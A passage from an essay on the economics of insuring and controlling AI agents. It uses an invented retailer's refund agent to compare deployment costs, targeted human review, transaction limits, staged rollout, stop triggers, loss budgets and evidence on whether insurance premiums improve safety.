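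The parties have already agreed on the evidence and on the market rate as the baseline. They don't have to decide which step failed, whether the model provider was at fault or whether the loss arose out of AI. The firm could have its money within days, and the deposit gives the provider a direct reason to prevent failures.

These advantages depend on having a clear test of success. For the refund agent, an evaluator would still have to decide what "exceptional circumstances" means, so the standard would move the main dispute to an earlier stage without resolving it. A short deadline for claims would exclude errors that nobody notices in time, but a longer one would keep the provider's money on deposit for longer. If the refund agent's provider had to deposit $140 for each request for 30 days, it would have about $5.8 million on deposit at any time.

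Hua and colleagues also underestimate the risk of some jobs. They describe how an error in a tax return can lead to penalties, audits and legal disputes, but later treat tax filing as a job in which the customer risks only the fee. If an error led to a $5,000 penalty, a customer who was refunded a $200 fee would still have to pay the penalty.

A payment fixed in advance can be more or less than the actual loss. If the agreement promised $100 for every wrong refund, the retailer would receive $78,000 for its 780 wrong refunds. That is more than the $55,000 from the hypothetical insurance policy but less than the $109,200 the retailer overpaid. A fixed payment would work much worse for PocketOS, where the cost of one command depended on whether the hosting company had kept a backup.

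## Using loss estimates to decide what an agent may do

The invented retailer now has a forecast loss of $370,000 a year, a quoted premium of $375,000 and some idea of which losses a policy would pay for. It can also use this information to decide whether to keep the agent, which of the agent's decisions to check, and how much money the agent may move before a person reviews its work.

### Whether to use the agent at all

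Xu and colleagues consider automation acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. The remaining risk includes both the average loss the firm keeps and the chance of a much worse year, so the full rule is

deploy if benefit > premium + retained loss + control cost + tail charge.

The benefit of using an agent is what the firm saves by not using its best alternative, including the cost of that alternative's mistakes. Suppose staff could handle all 500,000 refund requests at three minutes each and $40 an hour, for $1 million a year. Suppose they would also pay one refund in 2,000 twice, which would cost another $35,000. The retailer should not add the cost of staff being lenient about late refunds, because it measured the loss from the refund incident against what staff would have paid, which already includes that leniency.

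To calculate the tail charge, the retailer can start with its worst 5% of years, when the agent's losses average $2.3 million, or $1.93 million more than the expected loss. If the retailer keeps that $1.93 million available and could earn 10% a year by investing it elsewhere, the charge is $193,000.

| Yearly cost | Staff alone | Simple program plus staff | Agent, uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, fees and software | $1,000,000 | $530,000 | $60,000 |
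| Average losses from mistakes | $35,000 | $18,000 | $370,000 |
| Tail charge | Small | Small | $193,000 |
| Total | $1,035,000 | $548,000 | $623,000 |

The agent saves $412,000 compared with staff alone. But half of the requests might be routine enough for a simple program to approve, and using that program while staff handle the rest would cost $75,000 less than the agent. A manager who compares an agent only with the most expensive alternative will approve it too easily.

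The answer also depends on σ, the spread of the losses, which is uncertain. If σ is 2 instead of 1.5, the expected loss alone is $887,000, and the agent is a bad choice unless the retailer can control it much better.

### Which actions to check

A check is worth making when the loss it should avoid is greater than its cost. For a single refund, that means

p × c × A > k,

where p is the chance that the refund is wrong, c the share of wrong refunds a reviewer would stop, A the amount the retailer could not get back, and k the cost of the check. If a check costs $5 and reviewers stop 80% of wrong refunds, a $500 refund is worth checking when the chance of error is above 1.25%. For a $140 refund the threshold is about 4.5%, and for a $25 refund it is 25%.

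About 50,000 of the invented retailer's requests each year are for late refunds. Checking all of them, at $5 each, would cost $250,000. If the checks prevented 60% of the agent's losses on these requests, they would save about $222,000, which is $28,000 less than they cost. Checking only the 10,000 riskiest would cost $50,000. If that prevented 40% of the losses, it would save about $148,000, for a gain of $98,000. Checking the other 40,000 as well would cost another $200,000 and save only about $74,000 more.

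The targeted checks reduce the agent's total cost from $623,000 to $525,000, even if they catch only small mistakes and leave the tail charge unchanged. That is slightly less than the cost of the simple program plus staff, so the agent becomes worth using, but a modest forecasting error could eliminate the saving.

The gain depends on an accurate risk score. If the score were no better than chance, checking a fifth of the requests would avoid only a fifth of the $222,000, or about $44,000, and the checks would cost more than they saved. The retailer can test its score cheaply by having staff review some low-risk requests and comparing their error rate with that of the high-risk ones.

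Random checks can also reveal a pattern. Checking 20 randomly chosen late refunds a day would cost $36,500 a year. Staff would have disagreed with two or three of each day's 20 before the faulty update, and with about 13 on the first day after it. Stopping the agent that evening would have prevented eight of the nine days of overpayments, or about $97,000.

### A test of targeted review

Xu and colleagues tested targeted review on 1,000 real traces of coding agents. Their rule sends a run for review when the review should avoid more insured loss than it costs. They set the cost of a review at $20 to $220, depending on the customer. They compared this rule with one that intervenes on every deletion, database action or financial action, and with a panel of AI models that recommended which runs to review.

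| Policy | Share of runs reviewed | Average loss in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Intervene on dangerous types of action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| AI panel | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Review when the avoided loss exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The targeted rule matched the panel's tail loss with little more than a third of the reviews, but the comparison favours the rule. The researchers appear to have used the same dollar-loss formulas to choose which runs to review and to score the results, while the panel did not see the dollar amounts. The method also assumes that each review removes a set share of the loss, so the test can't show whether a reviewer would have noticed the problem. The result supports choosing reviews by their expected savings, but a refund team shouldn't expect the same protection by reviewing only 18.8% of its requests.

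The simulated portfolio also shows that review can make insurance worthwhile. Controls raised the share of runs worth insuring from 51.5% to 67.5% under the highest charge for tail risk, but lowered it from 100% to 91.6% when there was no tail charge. This drop should be impossible if the policy can always let the agent act unchecked, so the controls in this test were probably not always the cheapest option.

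### Insuring or keeping the risk

On average, the policy from the premium calculation costs the retailer $150,000 a year more than having no insurance. In return, the retailer's own losses in the worst 5% of years would average about $1.1 million instead of $2.3 million. They would still be large because the policy pays at most $1 million per event.

The table compares this policy with one that has a higher deductible and limit. Both premiums are based on the assumption that the insurer pays out 60% of premiums in claims. The tail charge is again 10% of the difference between a bad year and an average one.

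| Option | Premium | Average retained loss | Retained loss in worst 5% of years | Tail charge | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0 | $370,000 | $2.3 million | $193,000 | $563,000 |
| $50,000 deductible, $1 million limit | $375,000 | $145,000 | $1.1 million | $95,000 | $615,000 |
| $500,000 deductible, $5 million limit | $139,000 | $286,000 | $1.2 million | $90,000 | $515,000 |

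The first policy is worth buying only if raising money costs the retailer more than about 15% a year, so it is a poor deal for a retailer that can raise money at 10%. The second policy gives nearly the same protection in a bad year for much less, because the retailer no longer pays an insurer to cover losses it can afford. An insurer would probably charge more than $139,000 to cover rare, large losses, but the retailer could pay up to $48,000 more than that and still do better than with no insurance.

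A firm should buy more cover than this calculation suggests if a single bad year would bankrupt it or break the terms of a loan. It may also need a policy to win a customer's contract. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, large firms that could absorb their own losses often buy insurance to get help preventing losses and handling claims. A small retailer with no one who can investigate an agent might value that help more than the payout.

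The comparison assumes that the insurer pays every valid claim. If the retailer thought there was only a 70% chance that a given claim would fit the policy's wording, the extra cost of the first policy would rise from $150,000 to about $217,000 a year. The evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for insurers, cites a global study in which 92% of reported losses that might be insured fell within the policy. Yet Trout and colleagues report that among businesses with cyber insurance, policies cover only 28% of losses in the average breach, so a firm with a valid claim can still bear most of the loss.

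Surveys of demand are a weak guide to whether firms will buy at these prices. In a Geneva Association survey cited by Trout and colleagues, more than two thirds of business leaders were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated generative AI cover. For a firm that now spends $100,000 on insurance, that could mean as little as $10,000 extra.

### Transaction limits and permissions

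The retailer's $500 limit on each refund did not help in the refund incident because the average refund was $140. A daily limit on the total would have worked much better. Before the update, the agent would have paid about $7,500 a day on such requests, and afterwards it paid about $18,700. A $12,000 limit would have made it start sending late requests to staff on the first afternoon. The retailer would need a higher limit after the holidays, when more people return gifts late.

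In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes after a faulty deployment of ordinary software. Xu and colleagues use this case to set the scale of financial losses. US rules already required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits, but the regulator found Knight's inadequate. People were watching the firm's positions, but no automatic limit stopped the orders.

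The forecast can show how much such a limit is worth. Controls that capped the loss from any single event at $1 million would save the retailer an average of $48,000 a year and lower the average loss in the worst 5% of years to about $1.5 million. Including the reduction in the tail charge, the retailer could spend about $120,000 a year on those controls and break even.

An agent's permission to take an action should depend on whether somebody can undo it. On the scale that Xu and colleagues use for irreversibility, editing a file scores 0.10 if the system keeps earlier versions and 0.60 if it doesn't, so saving old versions cuts the action's risk score by five sixths without any change to the agent. The scores are the researchers' judgements, but the principle is sound. PocketOS's hosting company applied this principle when it began delaying deletions by its customers' programs. The retailer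 could hold late refunds for 24 hours so that staff could cancel a batch after discovering a bad update, although customers would wait a day longer for their money.

### Staged rollout

The retailer could send only 5% of requests to each new version of the agent at first. In the refund incident, the new version would have paid about 20 late refunds in three days, compared with about eight for the old version on the same requests. Chance would very rarely produce such a large difference. The overpayments by then would have been about $1,800 instead of $109,200.

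This works only if the vendor keeps both versions running, which the retailer's contract should require. A staged rollout is also unlikely to reveal rare failures. Two weeks at 5% would cover about 960 requests, and even if all of them went well, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 320.

A successful trial can also lead a firm to expand too quickly. Trout and colleagues report that, according to the insurance startup's partners, AI use typically jumps when a company moves from a trial to full operation. The retailer should therefore increase the agent's share in steps, such as 5%, 20% and 50%, and decide beforehand what error rate would stop the next increase.

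### Stop triggers and loss budgets

A stop trigger halts the agent automatically when a measurement crosses a set level. In their example of a coding agent changing the format of a live database, Xu and colleagues set the trigger at a 15% chance of loss and an irreversibility score of at least 0.5. The estimated chance of loss was 5.9% after the agent edited and tested its code. The database change would have raised it to 22.6%, so the trigger would have stopped the agent just before that step.

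A 15% threshold is too high for that example, though. The possible loss was $29,200, and the researchers estimated that a review for this kind of customer costs $80. Even at a 1% chance of loss, the expected loss is $292, so a reviewer who prevents half of such losses would save $146 on average, more than the review costs. A trigger for review should be based on the chance of loss multiplied by the amount at stake, as the researchers' own review rule is.

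A loss budget sets how much error a firm will accept over a period before it restricts the agent. Software teams already use error budgets for reliability. A team that promises 99.9% uptime can have about 43 minutes of downtime a month. If it uses up those minutes, it stops releasing new features until the service is stable.

A yearly budget in dollars would work badly for the retailer, because the total would mostly reflect luck with a few large events. A monthly limit on small errors would work better. If the retailer expects 20 a month, it could set the limit at 40, which it would almost never reach by chance if the forecast were right. On the 40th error, the agent would lose permission to decide late refunds until somebody found the cause and replayed past requests on a corrected version. Somebody outside the refund team should decide when to restore the permission, because the team saves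 money while the agent is running.

### Charging losses to the team that runs the agent

If the refund team keeps the wage savings but head office pays for the agent's mistakes, the team has a reason to give the agent too much authority. Charging the team for every loss would remove that incentive. But a $1 million loss could wipe out the team's budget for years, so its manager might refuse to use a worthwhile agent or try to hide the loss.

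Head office could instead act as an internal insurer. The team would pay the first $20,000 of each event and a fixed yearly charge for the expected losses above that amount. For the $105,000 refund incident, the team would pay $20,000 and head office $85,000. If the team wanted to raise the agent's payment limit from $500 to $5,000, head office would recalculate the yearly charge, so the team would see the cost of the extra risk before taking it. Head office could also halve the team's share if the team reported a problem within a day, since each day of delay in the refund incident cost about $12,100.

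### Whether insurance premiums make firms safer

Insurers could encourage all of these controls by charging less to firms that use them. The best-known success is the anaesthetists' Closed Claims programme, which pooled malpractice claims. The American Society of Anesthesiologists and the University of Washington began it in 1984, reasoning that premiums should fall if anaesthesia became safer (Posner, 2001, *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution*).

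In 1987 a malpractice insurer in Massachusetts agreed to give discounts of 15% to 20% to anaesthetists who followed monitoring standards and used devices that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reports that the insurer had been receiving six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. It received six more in the second half of 1987, none against participants in the programme. It then received none for 15 months and two in the following 11 months, one of which involved faulty equipment.

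These numbers are small, and some claims arrive long after the injury, so the most recent months would have looked good anyway. Turpin also worked for the anaesthetists' society. By her account, the Colorado insurer published safety guidelines without requiring them or offering a discount for following them, and claims and premiums still fell. So finding out which devices prevented injuries may have mattered more than the discounts.

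The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of large cyber insurers had loss ratios 29% lower than the market on average, and attribute part of the difference to better security among those insurers' customers. But some insurers will be lucky in any year, so sorting them by their results guarantees a gap. An insurer can also lower its losses by choosing safer customers, without improving anyone's security. In a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, described in Carrier Management, removing the riskiest 20% of customers reduced the loss ratio by about 16%.

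A German survey cited by Trout and colleagues is more useful because it compares firms' losses. Cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. The insured firms may have taken security more seriously to begin with, so this doesn't prove that insurance caused the difference.

Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, are more sceptical. They interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and reviewed earlier studies, one of which found that 45% of the pricing formulas filed with US regulators did not include security at all. Most security measures cost far more than the discount they earned. Woods and Moore also compare a discount for measures a firm already has to a cinema's student discount, which doesn't persuade anyone to go to university. A rational firm would already have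 bought any measure that pays for itself, because the firm benefits more than its insurer, which covers only part of the loss.

Competition makes this worse. Woods's *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* describes how brokers and their clients sought out the insurers with the lowest prices and least demanding standards, until ransomware losses made that approach too expensive. Insurers have since agreed on some requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025), most policies still encourage firms to manage the consequences of a breach more than to prevent one.

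Cyber insurers mostly set premiums by revenue or industry because they learn little from questionnaires about a firm's actual security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to have even more difficulty with AI systems, which are harder to assess. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that even crude premiums rise with activity and so discourage excessive risk. If the retailer's $375,000 premium depended only on its 500,000 requests, each request would cost $0.75, and the retailer would stop using the agent wherever it saved less than that. The retailer would still have no reason to make each decision safer. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he did this research before joining it.

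Discounts are most likely to work when an insurer can verify a safeguard and the discount saves the firm more than the safeguard costs. A 25% discount on the retailer's premium would be worth about $94,000, more than the $50,000 cost of checking the 10,000 riskiest requests. For a small shop that pays $2,000 for AI cover, the same discount would be worth $500, barely enough to pay an engineer for a day. Insurers could help such a shop more by telling it which safeguards work, as the anaesthetists' programme did. The shop also has enough reason to be careful already, because it pays for its everyday mistakes itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers have more potential to improve safety against rare disasters, which firms tend to neglect, than against small losses.

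### Hidden incidents and harms to customers

Insurance can also make it harder to learn from mistakes. Schwarcz and Wolff write that the lawyers cyber insurers provide after a breach sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the record could help someone sue. Trout concedes that these lawyers sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings even with the insured firm. If that happened after the refund incident, the retailer might never learn that its vague rule had made the loss larger.

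The law professors Hyman and Silver reject the similar belief that malpractice lawsuits harm patients by making doctors hide their mistakes, and cite anaesthesia as a counterexample. Lawsuits did produce the files that the Closed Claims programme studied. But a firm can hide a week of overgenerous refunds much more easily than a doctor can hide a death during surgery.

Trout favours disclosure laws and clearer rules about who pays. In the 1910s, US employers became liable for workplace injuries whether or not they had been negligent, so they had less to gain from hiding negligence. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, although some of the decline probably came from better machinery.

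In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat argue that insurers sometimes shift losses to their customers or to victims instead of preventing them. A loss budget can lead a team inside a firm to do the same. If the retailer counts only money wrongly paid, the refund team can meet its budget by making the agent refuse every late request. In the refund incident, staff would have paid 420 of the 1,200 customers. Refusing them all would have cost those 420 customers $58,800 in nine days, while the budget showed no errors. To prevent this, the retailer should check a sample of refusals and count each dollar wrongly refused as a dollar lost.
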